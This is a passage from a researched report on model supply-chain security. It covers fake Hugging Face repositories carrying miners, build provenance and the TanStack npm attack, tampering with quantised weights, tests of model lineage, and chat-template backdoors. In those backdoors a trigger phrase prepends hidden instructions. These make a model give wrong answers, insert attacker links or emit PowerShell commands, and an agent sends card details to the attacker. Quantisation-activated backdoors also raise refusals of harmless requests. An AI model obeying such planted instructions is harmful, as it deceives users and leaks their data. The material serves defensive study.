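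The most popular repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. Its script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, disguised it as part of Linux and restarted it whenever someone stopped it. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control, and a later one could break out of a container and take over the host. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the repository, which had 28,412 downloads by October 28. Pluto Security warns that the download count is not the number of infected servers. It estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000.

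Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the first accounts after complaints. Within days, 19 new repositories appeared. Blocking known bad accounts or signers does little against an attacker who can easily open new ones. Accepting only signers on a list works better, because a new account is not on it.

The attacker could have signed each repository from a new e-mail account, which would have satisfied a user who checks only that a signature exists. A user who requires a signature from Qwen's developers at Alibaba would have rejected all 31 repositories. But strangers often make small test models for their own use and share them. Someone looking for one may not expect it to come from Alibaba, and so would not know whose signature to require. They could refuse every unknown signer and do without the test model, or run it in a sandbox with remote code turned off.

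### Whose signature the small company could expect

The small company chose its GGUF file because it had the right name and plenty of downloads. The fake OpenAI release had a convincing name and far more downloads than most genuine models, so neither a name nor a download count is a good reason to trust an account. HiddenLayer also found six repositories from another account with nearly the same malicious script, five of which had "GGUF" in their names. The malware was in the Python script, so a user who opened only a GGUF file in llama.cpp would not have run it.

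If the owner of the account that made the company's file began signing releases, the certificate might name an address the company didn't recognize, such as `converter@mail.example`. The company could still record the address and require it for every later version, a practice called trust on first use. If someone then stole the account's Hugging Face password, or registered the account's name after the owner had deleted the account, the attacker's file would fail the check. The check would not protect the company if the owner of `converter@mail.example` had been malicious from the start.

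To do better, the company needs a source outside the hub. The model's developer might offer its own signed GGUF copy, or use its website to recommend a converter and list that converter's signing identity. The company would then know which signer to expect before its first download.

Until then, besides pinning the hash, the employee should record the account's full name and the revision, and keep a copy of the file in the company's storage. Otherwise, a colleague who replaces the computer next year may search for the model by name and download whatever the current owner of that name has uploaded.

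## Provenance: what a record of how something was built proves

A signature can confirm who released a file, but it does not show how the file was made. Provenance is the record of how it was made, including which system produced it and from what. Suppose a laboratory publishes a program's source code and a signed, ready-built copy. The copy might still contain something that is not in the published code, because an employee used the wrong version or an intruder tampered with the build. A provenance record names the version of the code and the system that built the copy, so a user can compare both with what the laboratory has announced.

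SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, describes two attacks that a record of how the software was built could have exposed. In one, someone published a version of The Great Suspender, a browser extension, that did not come from its supposed source code. In the other, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where Codecov, a software-testing company, let customers download its program.

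### Attestations, build levels and bills of materials

Provenance usually comes as an attestation, a signed statement about a particular artifact. The open-source project in-toto maintains a common format for attestations, which can cover any aspect of how someone produced a piece of software. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has three main parts:

- the subject, which gives the artifact's name and hash, such as `summariser.zip` and 2cf24dba
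- the predicate type, which identifies the kind of claim, such as build provenance
- the predicate, which is the claim itself, for example that the laboratory's release workflow built the file from version 1.4 of its code

The statement contains the file's hash, so nobody can reuse the statement for a different file. Whether the claim is true depends on how the signer knows it and whether anyone could have interfered.

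SLSA's build levels grade how hard it would be to interfere. The table follows SLSA's *Build*, the part of the framework that defines them.

| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record itself | Tampering after the build |
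| 3 | A build service that also stops builds from influencing one another or reaching its signing secrets | Tampering during the build |

A hosted build service, such as GitHub Actions, is a set of servers that build software for many customers. A dishonest developer can easily forge the record at level 1, but at level 2 the service writes it.

A bill of materials is a simpler record that lists what is in a product. For a program, it lists the software packages inside, and for a model it could list the base model, the datasets and the training software. SLSA's developers compare a bill of materials to the ingredient list on a food package, and SLSA to the hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that make the list believable.

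Bills of materials for models are less developed than those for software. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) describe one framework, AIBOM, that covers a model's software dependencies and metadata. They knew of no system except their own that used such a format to track the components of the model itself. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, writes that the two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can record which model another came from but offer no cryptographic way to verify it. A developer can sign a bill of materials, but the signature only shows the user who wrote it. If the developer leaves out a dataset, the user usually can't tell from the weights.

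A build level does not show that the producer is honest, and it covers only one artifact, so a program built at level 3 may include packages that have no provenance. This matters for AI because training and running models involves so much software. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects that companies use for this work and found that the projects together depend on 11,508 packages.

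### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a group of open-source libraries for building websites, distributed through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. One of the libraries has more than 12.7 million downloads a week. An automated workflow on GitHub Actions builds and publishes each release. GitHub gives the workflow a short-lived token, which npm accepts in place of a password. The same token serves as the identity for keyless signing.

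InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that on May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. They did not steal a password or an npm token. According to Unit 42, they combined three weaknesses in how the project used GitHub Actions:

1. The attackers made a copy of TanStack's code and proposed a change to the original, as anyone may do. One of TanStack's workflows tested such proposals with the project's own privileges, so it gave a stranger's code access it should not have had.
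2. That code put altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the project's workflows shared to save time.
3. About eight hours later, a maintainer added an unrelated change. The release workflow started, fetched the altered files from the cache and ran them. They took the workflow's token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because its tests had failed. npm accepted the 84 packages anyway, and each had valid provenance.

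The packages stole cloud keys and other credentials from people who installed them, then used those credentials to infect other projects. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages, including the official JavaScript library for using Mistral AI's models. *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), by the software company Grafana Labs, reports that the attackers got into the company's GitHub environment but not into its customers' production systems.

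### An accurate record of a compromised build

The provenance of the malicious packages correctly listed GitHub's servers as the builder, TanStack's repository as the source and the release workflow on the main branch as the process. The build service recorded which workflow it ran, but it could not detect that one of the cached files came from an attacker.

SLSA's developers acknowledge that the TanStack attack would have passed even if a user had checked for the expected builder, repository and workflow as well as a valid signature. The attackers got around this check by working inside the real pipeline. The check does protect against a stranger who uploads an imitation from another repository, because that person cannot obtain a record that names TanStack's repository.

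Several early reports overstated the build level of these packages' provenance. npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, according to SLSA's developers, but Kurmi (2026), of StepSecurity, which detected the attack, and Unit 42 both wrote that the packages carried valid level 3 provenance. Level 3 forbids three things that happened in this attack: one build put false entries into a cache that another build used, a build gained access to the identity that signs the provenance, and one build influenced a later one. A build service that met level 3 would therefore have blocked this route.

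SLSA's developers have an interest in defending their framework, but the published requirements support their argument. The argument is less reassuring for users, because a package's level depends on how the build service works internally, and users have to find out which level the service really meets. If two security companies that investigated the attack got the level wrong, most users probably would too.

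To reach level 3 on GitHub, developers currently have to build through a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so their users depend on whoever controls that workflow. Level 3 also would not have corrected TanStack's first mistake, which was running strangers' code in a workflow with the project's privileges. Such a workflow can also expose publishing passwords, which an attacker could use without tampering with the build.

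The best-known attack on a build system is an older one, on SolarWinds, a company that sells network-management software. Attackers broke into its build platform and installed a program that added malicious code during each build. SolarWinds then distributed the result as its own product. SLSA's developers argue that a platform with stronger protection would have made this harder, but every SLSA build level relies on the platform being trustworthy. An attacker with full control of the platform could make it sign false records, which is worse than the TanStack attack, where the records were true.

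### Later attacks with valid provenance

On May 12, someone published the source code of the TanStack malware, which let other attackers copy the method. *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on June 1 an attacker published malicious versions of 32 packages from the software company Red Hat within 72 seconds. According to Unit 42, the attacker used an employee's GitHub account to add unreviewed code. Red Hat's own workflows built that code and issued valid provenance for it.

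Two more cases followed in late summer. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions of a tool for web developers, all with valid provenance. In September, an attacker gained access to the repository of `dforge-mcp`, a package that connects AI models to other software, rewrote its release workflow and published a malicious version that remained the latest for about 36 minutes. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) quotes the security company CloudSEK: "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest."

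The provenance record was still useful after that attack. It is in Sigstore's public log and identifies the exact change the workflow built the malicious version from, so anyone can find what the attacker added. Without it, investigators would have had to work this out from the package.

GitHub owns both npm and GitHub Actions. On July 28, *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) announced that GitHub had changed both services over the previous months to disrupt such attacks. The August and September cases came later, so the changes have not ended the problem.

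### Which controls could have caught the attacks

The TanStack and Red Hat packages both had valid provenance. TanStack's source code was clean but the build was compromised, whereas Red Hat's build service correctly built source code that was already malicious, so the two cases call for different defences.

| Control | TanStack | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Check that valid provenance exists | Passes | Passes |
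| Check for the expected builder and repository | Passes | Passes |
| Build service at level 3 | Blocks the route | Builds the malicious code faithfully |
| Proof that someone reviewed the source | Passes, because the source was clean | Fails, because the code skipped review |
| Alert when a failed workflow publishes | Raises an alarm | Helps only if the workflow fails |
| Independent rebuild from the same source | Avoids the altered cache | Reproduces the malicious code |

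SLSA's newer Source Track provides proof of review by recording how each change entered a repository, who made it and whether the project's review rules applied. A user's program can require this record along with the build provenance. Then, if the project requires a second person to approve changes, an attacker who has stolen one developer's account still needs that approval.

In an independent rebuild, another organisation builds the package from the same source on its own machines and publishes the result. Anyone who installed that copy would not have received the altered files, because the rebuild would not have used TanStack's cache. If the software builds identically every time, anyone can also compare the two copies, and a difference would reveal the tampering.

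The easiest safeguard would have been an alert for workflow runs that publish packages but fail. Both TanStack runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, which should never happen in a normal release. SLSA's developers estimate that an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. That may be generous, since InfoQ reports that outside researchers spotted the packages within about 20 minutes. TanStack said the attack could have stayed hidden much longer if the malware had not accidentally broken the tests. The alert would not catch a more careful attacker who left the tests working.

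Unit 42 blames a different setting, which made npm trust TanStack's whole repository instead of only one workflow on a protected branch. The stricter setting would presumably have accepted the stolen token too, because the token came from the release workflow on the main branch. It might have done more against the Red Hat attacker, who bypassed the normal process for changing the code.

Few users can check all these records for every package they install. SLSA therefore suggests that a trusted organisation check them and publish one signed summary, although users would then have to trust that organisation's judgment. A company can pin a release's hash without such help. If it had pinned an earlier TanStack release, it would have received none of the 84 malicious versions, unless it changed the pin before anyone reported the attack.

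### Why users cannot check training by repeating it

Rebuilding works for ordinary software because the same source code and tools can produce the same bytes each time. Training a model usually doesn't produce the same bytes twice, even with the same data, code and machines. One reason is that rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of each number and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total stays at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

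Real processors keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the last digit. A graphics processor adds many numbers at once, and the order can vary from run to run. The training software may also choose a different method for the same calculation, and an updated driver can alter the results. Training adjusts the weights in millions of small steps, each starting from the result of the last, so these differences grow, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain.

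Even if a developer could make a training run repeatable, hardly anyone else could check it, because only a few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch and many keep their training data secret. The record also has to be made during training, because nobody can recreate it later by repeating the run.

Suppose an intruder breaks into a laboratory's training servers and plants a backdoor in the weights. The laboratory's system attests to the run as usual. An outsider with enough money could repeat the training on clean machines, but the weights would differ even if the original run had been honest, so the difference would not be evidence of tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus write that SLSA and in-toto do not close this gap but "relocate it", because users must trust both the machines that ran the training and whoever attests to it.

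Cesarano and Monperrus propose reducing what outsiders have to take on trust by dividing the process into steps. Preparing the data and converting the finished weights to another format can give the same result every time, so an outsider with the inputs could repeat those steps and compare hashes. Only the training step would still need an attestation. They also mention checking whether a second run's results fall within an expected range, without requiring identical bytes. That range has to allow for the normal differences between honest runs, so a small backdoor might fit within it.

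### Recording the training as it happens

Many laboratories log their training runs with tools such as MLflow or Weights & Biases, which helps engineers compare experiments. Spoczynski and colleagues note that these logs are typically unauthenticated, so an intruder or the laboratory itself could change them afterwards. Their system, Atlas, aims to produce a record that even the company running the servers cannot forge.

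Atlas relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps its memory separate from the rest of the machine and can report which software it is running. Before training starts, a program called the attestation client checks this report. The client hashes all the training inputs, such as the dataset and the starting model, and monitors the run. At the end, it hashes the new weights and signs a record of the inputs, outputs and environment with a key that the protected hardware created.

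Each record also contains the hash of the record for the step before it, so a user can follow the chain from the released model through fine-tuning and training to the prepared data. A missing or altered record breaks the chain. The records go into a transparency log based on Sigstore's Rekor, along with the correct hashes for the approved data and software. A verification service compares the recorded hashes with the correct ones. If someone had slipped an altered package into the training software through a shared cache, as at TanStack, its hash should not match the approved one. The comparison can catch this only if the client measures that package and someone has supplied the correct hash for it.

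Spoczynski and colleagues tested their Atlas prototype by fine-tuning BERT, an older and fairly small language model, and a model that ranks search results. The prototype added less than 8% to the training time. They also cite Chrapek and colleagues, who ran models such as Llama 2 in protected hardware and measured a slowdown of less than 10%. Many companies would accept these slowdowns, but neither figure comes from a frontier training run, which spreads the work over thousands of graphics processors. Atlas used Intel's protection for the main processor, and the researchers, who work at Intel, say that supporting attestation for graphics processors remains difficult. Cesarano and Monperrus wrote in April 2026 that hardware attestation did not yet exist at the scale of frontier training.

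Atlas also assumes that the hardware works correctly and has no known flaws, and that the operators of the log and the verification service are honest. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks and attacks that extract secrets by measuring the hardware's behaviour. This exclusion is significant because they treat the company that runs the servers as a possible attacker, and that company has physical access to the machines.

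Sharif proposes a longer chain, from the training data to each answer the model gives. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit such a draft, and this one is not a standard. It is dated March 31, 2026, and was due to expire on October 2.

The developer hashes every document in the training data, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one hash remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the developer prove that a particular document was in the collection without revealing the others. The developer signs the final hash, then signs the weights along with a reference to that hash. Further signed records cover any quantised copy and the server that runs the model. The server signs each answer so that a customer can trace it back through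 these records.

Atlas requires evidence from the hardware that performed the training. The draft requires hardware evidence only when a company puts the model on a server, so the link between the data and the weights is the developer's own claim. A developer could sign a clean collection of documents and train on a different one, and every signature would still be valid. The record also has fields for stating that all the data is licensed and that a search for poisoned documents found none, but a signature does not prove either statement.

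Sharif acknowledges that someone who steals the developer's main key could forge the entire chain, and recommends keeping the key in special hardware and requiring several people to take part in each use. The draft includes no measurements of the scheme's overhead. Signing one release takes little work, but a busy service would have to sign every answer and publish new keys at least once a month.

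Provenance is more useful to the small company for llama.cpp than for the model. Because llama.cpp's source code is public, a record from a well-protected build service can connect the program to code that other people have read, and a third party can rebuild the program to check the record. Even a complete record for the weights would leave the company relying on the developer and its hardware, and would not show whether the training data was poisoned. The company's GGUF file has no such record.

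## Derivation: quantised and fine-tuned copies of a signed model

Even if the developer of the small company's model signed its release, the signature would not match any quantised copy, so the company could not use it to tell whether its 4-bit file was faithful or had been tampered with.

The company needs to know whether its file came from the developer's model, and whether the converter did anything besides convert it. For a quantised copy, repeating the conversion and comparing hashes can in principle answer both questions. This does not work for a fine-tuned copy, because a second training run produces different bytes, so researchers look for statistical traces of the original model instead.

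### What determines the bytes of a quantised copy

Liu and Tsai write quantisation as a function, Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E). Q is the quantised file and T is the conversion, which has five inputs:

- W, the full-precision weights
- θ, the recipe, which sets the number format of each tensor (a "4-bit" file often keeps some tensors at higher precision)
- C, the calibration data, an optional set of measurements of which weights matter most, which the converter makes by running the model on sample text
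- M, the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata
- E, the build environment, meaning the release of the conversion program, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings

The build environment matters because some builds of llama.cpp round differently from others. For each block of weights, llama.cpp tries several scales and keeps the one that best reproduces the original values. This search involves many calculations of the form a × b + c. Some builds round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only once, at the end.

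Suppose a computer keeps three digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 + 0.006. The product is 5.6088. If the computer rounds it to 5.61 before adding 0.006, it gets 5.616, which rounds to 5.62. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 5.6148, which rounds to 5.61. A difference this small can make the search choose another scale, so the program stores different numbers for the block.

Liu and Tsai used the same release of llama.cpp to quantise identical weights on an Apple computer and a Linux PC. In three of the four formats they tried, the two machines produced different files. When they built llama.cpp with a setting that forces separate rounding, the files matched in all four formats, and the change in the model's quality was too small to distinguish from chance. llama.cpp does not use this setting by default, and a proposal to adopt it was still open in September 2026.

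### How many published copies anyone could check

A converter's signature shows only who made Q. To check whether Q is a faithful copy of W, someone has to compute Q again, which requires every input to the conversion.

Liu and Tsai took the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face in August 2026 and dropped two that contained no weights. They checked one file from each of the other 198, and none contained a record of all the inputs used to make it. For 148 of the 198, however, anyone could retrieve full-precision weights and any calibration data the converter had used. That count accepts weights from the repository of the declared base model, which may be only the parent of the fine-tuned model that was converted. If the GGUF repository itself has to include the full-precision weights, the number falls to 111.

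The result was zero partly because GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. The researchers also searched the repositories' description pages. Nineteen listed the llama.cpp release, but none listed the compiler, processor type or rounding setting.

A file can sometimes be reproduced even when a record is missing, as a trial on four Qwen models showed. Their publisher discloses more than most, including the full-precision weights, the calibration data and the llama.cpp release. The researchers tried to rebuild a 4-bit and an 8-bit file for each model. Using only the disclosed information, they reproduced one of the eight, an 8-bit file.

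The exact recipe and the rounding setting were missing. The publisher's recipe kept some tensors at higher precision than the standard "4-bit" option does. The description page did not mention this, but the researchers could read the recipe from the finished file. With both settings supplied, they reproduced seven of the eight files bit for bit on the Linux PC and five on the Apple computer. In two of the Apple failures, only one tensor differed, because the machines stored zero in different ways.

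The remaining file came from an older release of llama.cpp, which adapted its conversion code to the processor of the machine that built it. None of the six configurations the researchers tried reproduced that file. The trial therefore suggests that recent copies from a careful publisher can be checked, but it does not estimate how many of the 198 can be.

Calibration data causes a further problem because recomputing it may not reproduce it exactly. For one model, the researchers recomputed the data from the same sample text, and all 186 sets of measurements came out slightly different, typically by about 0.005%. When they quantised the model with their own measurements, 141 of its 335 tensors changed. A publisher who uses calibration data therefore has to release the exact calibration file.

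### Why a near match is not enough

A rebuild that almost matches the published file may seem safe to accept, because harmless differences in the build environment look unlike crude tampering. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Liu and Tsai found that such differences changed 0.22% of the 4-bit file's weights, mostly by tiny amounts. An attacker who moves a weight to the next of its 16 possible values typically changes it about 20 times as much.

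A statistical test can use this gap to detect tampering, but only above a certain amount. The test reliably detected edits to 0.02% of the 4-bit weights if the user knew which two environments to compare. If the user had to allow for any of the five pairs in the study, edits to up to about 0.2% of the weights, or some two million, could go undetected.

An attacker who carefully chooses which weights to change can change far fewer of them. The researchers made small edits to the numbers that represent a single token, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistics detected the change. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

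Checking a random sample of blocks also works badly against a small edit. If an attacker has altered m of a file's N blocks and the user rebuilds k blocks chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one altered block is about 1 − e^(−km/N). A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. If 100 were altered, the user would have to rebuild about 810,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and would still need to download the whole original to verify the inputs.

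Liu and Tsai therefore recommend exact rebuilding. The converter would sign a manifest that identifies all five inputs. Independent organisations would then repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a transparency log, which most users could check instead of repeating the conversion themselves. The manifest would identify the calibration data, but someone would still have to judge whether that data was harmless.

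### When honest quantisation activates an attack

Exact rebuilding assumes that the full-precision weights are sound. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can prepare weights that behave well at full precision but badly once quantised, even if the person who quantises them is honest.

The attack is possible because many original values round to the same stored value. If the stored values are 0.1 apart, both 0.46 and 0.54 become 0.5. An attacker can therefore train a harmful model, then retrain it to behave well at full precision while keeping most weights within the ranges that round to the harmful model's stored values. In the popular GGUF formats, the range for one weight depends on the others in its block, so an attacker cannot calculate it exactly, but the researchers found that an estimate was good enough.

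The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a common 4-bit format. Each row is a separate attack.

| Share of answers | Untouched model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in which a scanner found no security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention a planted brand name | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

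Someone who tested the full-precision version would have thought it wrote safer code than the untouched model. A single attack could target nine GGUF formats at once, although its effect on code was usually weaker. With this attack, the signature on the original is valid and a rebuild of the copy matches exactly, yet the copy is harmful.

The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters. The attack may also be harder to carry out than the table suggests. Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a smaller model in a preliminary test and did not get a working attack. But the attack was not their main subject, and an attacker would have more reason to keep trying.

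Egashira and colleagues also tested a defence that adds a little random noise to the weights before quantising them. This moves many weights out of the ranges that the attacker chose. The defence restored the security of the code, but the right amount of noise was ten times larger for one model than for another. Too much noise makes the model worse, and the researchers could find the right amount only by trial. *ReQOR* (2026) more realistically assumes that the defender does not know whether the model is compromised or what the attack would do. It repairs changes that quantisation causes inside the model, using only harmless requests to find them.

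The attacker has to control the full-precision weights, so a conversion of a trusted developer's signed original carries less risk than a conversion of a stranger's improved version, even when the same honest person makes both.

### Fine-tuned and merged models

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, and merging combines the weights of several models, often as a weighted average. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites earlier research that found that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. When a model's page does name a parent, Hugging Face does not check the claim.

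Tests of descent look for similarities that independent training would not produce. The test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of a model's hidden units, the small components of each layer. This order is arbitrary and depends on the random numbers used to start training. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If most pairs occupy the same positions, the models probably share an origin. Unrelated models would line up perfectly by chance one time in six in a layer with three units, but real layers have thousands, which makes a chance match extremely unlikely.

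The researchers compared 21 models in 210 pairs and identified all 69 that were related. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. Under its assumptions, the test gives the exact probability of such a match between independent models, so the user can choose the false-alarm rate.

An attacker can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units, which does not change the model's answers. The second version withstands both shuffling and the retraining of individual layers, but it has no exact guarantee.

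Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that compares small samples of two models' weights, so a user needs to download only 100 to 300 megabytes. It also reads GGUF files. On a scale where 1 means the weights point in exactly the same direction, a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

The tool can also estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merge. If a merged weight is 0.3 and the two parents have 0.2 and 0.6, the first parent contributed three quarters. The tool fits these proportions to about half a million sampled weights for each type of tensor. For one merge of three models, it estimated shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, and the published recipe was 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The user has to supply the list of possible parents, and the estimate is misleading if the list leaves one out.

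When the weights are not available, a tester can compare the models' answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send both models random prompts and count how often they choose the same next token. They conclude that the models are related only if the count is clearly higher than it is for several unrelated models. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, ask multiple-choice questions on which the original model reliably picks the same wrong answer, one that copies tend to inherit and unrelated models rarely pick.

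| Test | What it compares | Related models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | 0 of 69 pairs | The user sets the rate |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of the weights | 0 of 13 models | 0 of 107 pairs |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to 3,000 prompts | 10% to 20% | 5% to 10% of positive results |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers to selected questions | 12.2% | 1% of unrelated pairs |

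The perfect scores come from small samples. Even with no false alarms in 107 pairs, the true rate could still be 2% or 3%, which would mean many false alarms on a large hub. Tests that compare answers can also mistake two independent medical models for relatives because both models learned from similar data. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports false-alarm rates near zero on about 700 fine-tuned or quantised variants, but these came from only five base models.

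Each method also fails in some cases. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that heavy fine-tuning weakens some comparisons of weights, and that direct comparison does not work on GPTQ, another quantisation format. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) found that earlier weight tests recognise models with a common base but cannot distinguish different sizes in one series from unrelated models. Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The two tests that compare answers assume that nobody is trying to evade them.

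A more basic limit is that a test of descent can miss tampering. The small edits that made a model output "hot" would hardly affect its similarity to the original, so a backdoored copy could pass as a true descendant. The test is more useful for catching a model released under a false name, or for identifying which models inherit a flaw found in their common parent.

### Converting the signed original

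The small company can avoid the unknown converter by doing the conversion itself. It would download the developer's original release, verify the signature against an identity it learned from the developer's website, and run llama.cpp's conversion and quantisation programs in a disconnected virtual machine. This takes about 33 gigabytes of disk space for the original, an intermediate GGUF file of the same size and the 4-bit result. llama.cpp quantises on the main processor, so the small graphics card is not a problem.

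The employee should record the llama.cpp release, the recipe and the rounding setting, and pin the hash of the finished file. Leaving out calibration data makes the conversion easier to repeat. A colleague can repeat the conversion on a second computer with separate rounding turned on. Matching hashes would be good evidence that nothing on the first machine had altered the file.

If the developer does not sign its releases, the company can download the original model from the account that the developer's website links to. This is weaker evidence that the original is authentic, but the company still avoids having to trust someone else's conversion. If the company later wants a fine-tuned model, it could fine-tune the verified original. A stranger's fine-tuned model might pass a test of whether it descends from the original, but the company would have no way to check what the extra training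 had added.

The company should also repeat its trial on invented letters using the new 4-bit file, because good results from the full-precision original would not rule out behaviour that appears only after quantisation.

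## Behaviour: what a genuine and isolated model can still do

Suppose the small company has itself converted the developer's signed original, pinned the hash of the result and run the model in a sandbox without network access. A customer writes that a heater burned her hand and asks for a refund. The model's summary mentions the refund but not the burn. The file is genuine and nothing has escaped from the sandbox, but the company may go on selling a dangerous heater.

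The argument that this can happen has four premises:

- A signature check depends only on the bytes and the signer's key, so its result is the same however the model behaves.
- A sandbox limits what a program can reach, but the model's answers have to leave it to be of any use.
- An answer can cause harm by itself if a person or another program acts on it.
- Nobody can yet rule out harmful answers by inspecting or testing a model.

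The claim about signatures follows from how they work, although a valid signature can be indirect evidence of good behaviour because it ties the model to its developer, and a well-known developer has a reputation to lose. How far the claim about sandboxes holds depends on what the model is allowed to output. If it can only choose one of five departments for each letter, the worst it can do is send letters to the wrong department. If it writes a free-text summary, it can include a false statement, a link or a command. The claims about harmful answers and the limits of testing need evidence, which researchers have gathered for both chat templates and weights.

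### Instructions hidden in the chat template

Someone who redistributes a model can add a hidden instruction to its chat template and leave the weights alone, as Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, described. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, then measured how well this works. Their altered template T′ behaves differently from the original T only when the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase τ:

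T′(m) = π + T(m) if the latest message contains τ
T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

Here m is the conversation and π is the attacker's instruction, which goes at the start of the text the model reads, ahead of any instructions from the company running it. Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as before, so ordinary testing finds nothing wrong.

The researchers tested 18 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on short factual questions. The trigger was the phrase "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers. With both the altered template and the trigger, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. With only one of the two, it changed by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, one model wrote that Nikola Tesla's father wanted his son to become a doctor, when he actually wanted his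 son to become a priest.

In another test, the hidden instruction made the models add an attacker's web address to their answers. They did so in 90% of cases when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a part of the answer that a web page would not display, and 67% when it was encoded. The paper's abstract gives success rates above 80%, but the rate for encoded addresses was lower.

According to the abstract, the results also hold across 18 models and four programs for running them, but the comparison of programs used only three models. The attack worked about equally well in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. The remaining models would probably give similar results, because each program applies the template before the model receives any text. *BadTemplate* (2026), a separate paper, describes a similar attack on models that classify text.

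An agent can do more damage than a chat program because it acts on the model's output without waiting for a person. Fogel and colleagues had an agent buy two items from a mock shop. When the payment form appeared, the agent first sent the card details and address to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. It did this in all four trials that reached the payment form, and in none of three trials with other tasks.

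In larger tests with three models, the hidden instruction succeeded on one set of tasks in 61% of triggered attempts with a Mistral model, 69% with OpenAI's gpt-oss and 19% with Qwen3. In most of its failures, Qwen3 either focused on the user's task or ran out of space for its reasoning; it did not refuse the instruction.

The paper's claim that the attack bypassed every defence is slightly too strong. On a second set of tasks, one defence cut the attack's success rate against the Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but the defence was impractical because the model then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

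Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning when the researchers uploaded altered models. The templates used only ordinary commands, so they contained none of the malicious code these scanners look for. Someone reading a template could easily miss the researchers' additions, which took up fewer than ten lines in templates that may run to hundreds. A user can find them by comparing the template in a downloaded file, line by line, with the one in the developer's own repository.

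This check suits a company with one file better than a hub with 180,000 GGUF repositories, because many publishers change templates for good reasons. A hub could instead search for suspicious patterns, such as template code that checks for a particular phrase and then adds an instruction. Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled attacker could disguise such patterns.

### The Malspark scan

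Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, an earlier study of about 156,000 GGUF models, found no malicious template and called the risk plausible but unexploited. By late November 2026, the risk had been exploited. Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) reports that the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total.

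In both campaigns, the harm came from the model's text, which went to a user in one and to a coding agent in the other. Opening these files did nothing to the computer.

The first account, Mir2k, uploaded two models with a Windows program appended after the weights, where llama.cpp and similar software never read it. The templates were clean until November 26, when the attacker replaced them with versions that made the models begin every answer with a line of commands. If a user pasted that line into PowerShell, the Windows command program, the commands extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency.

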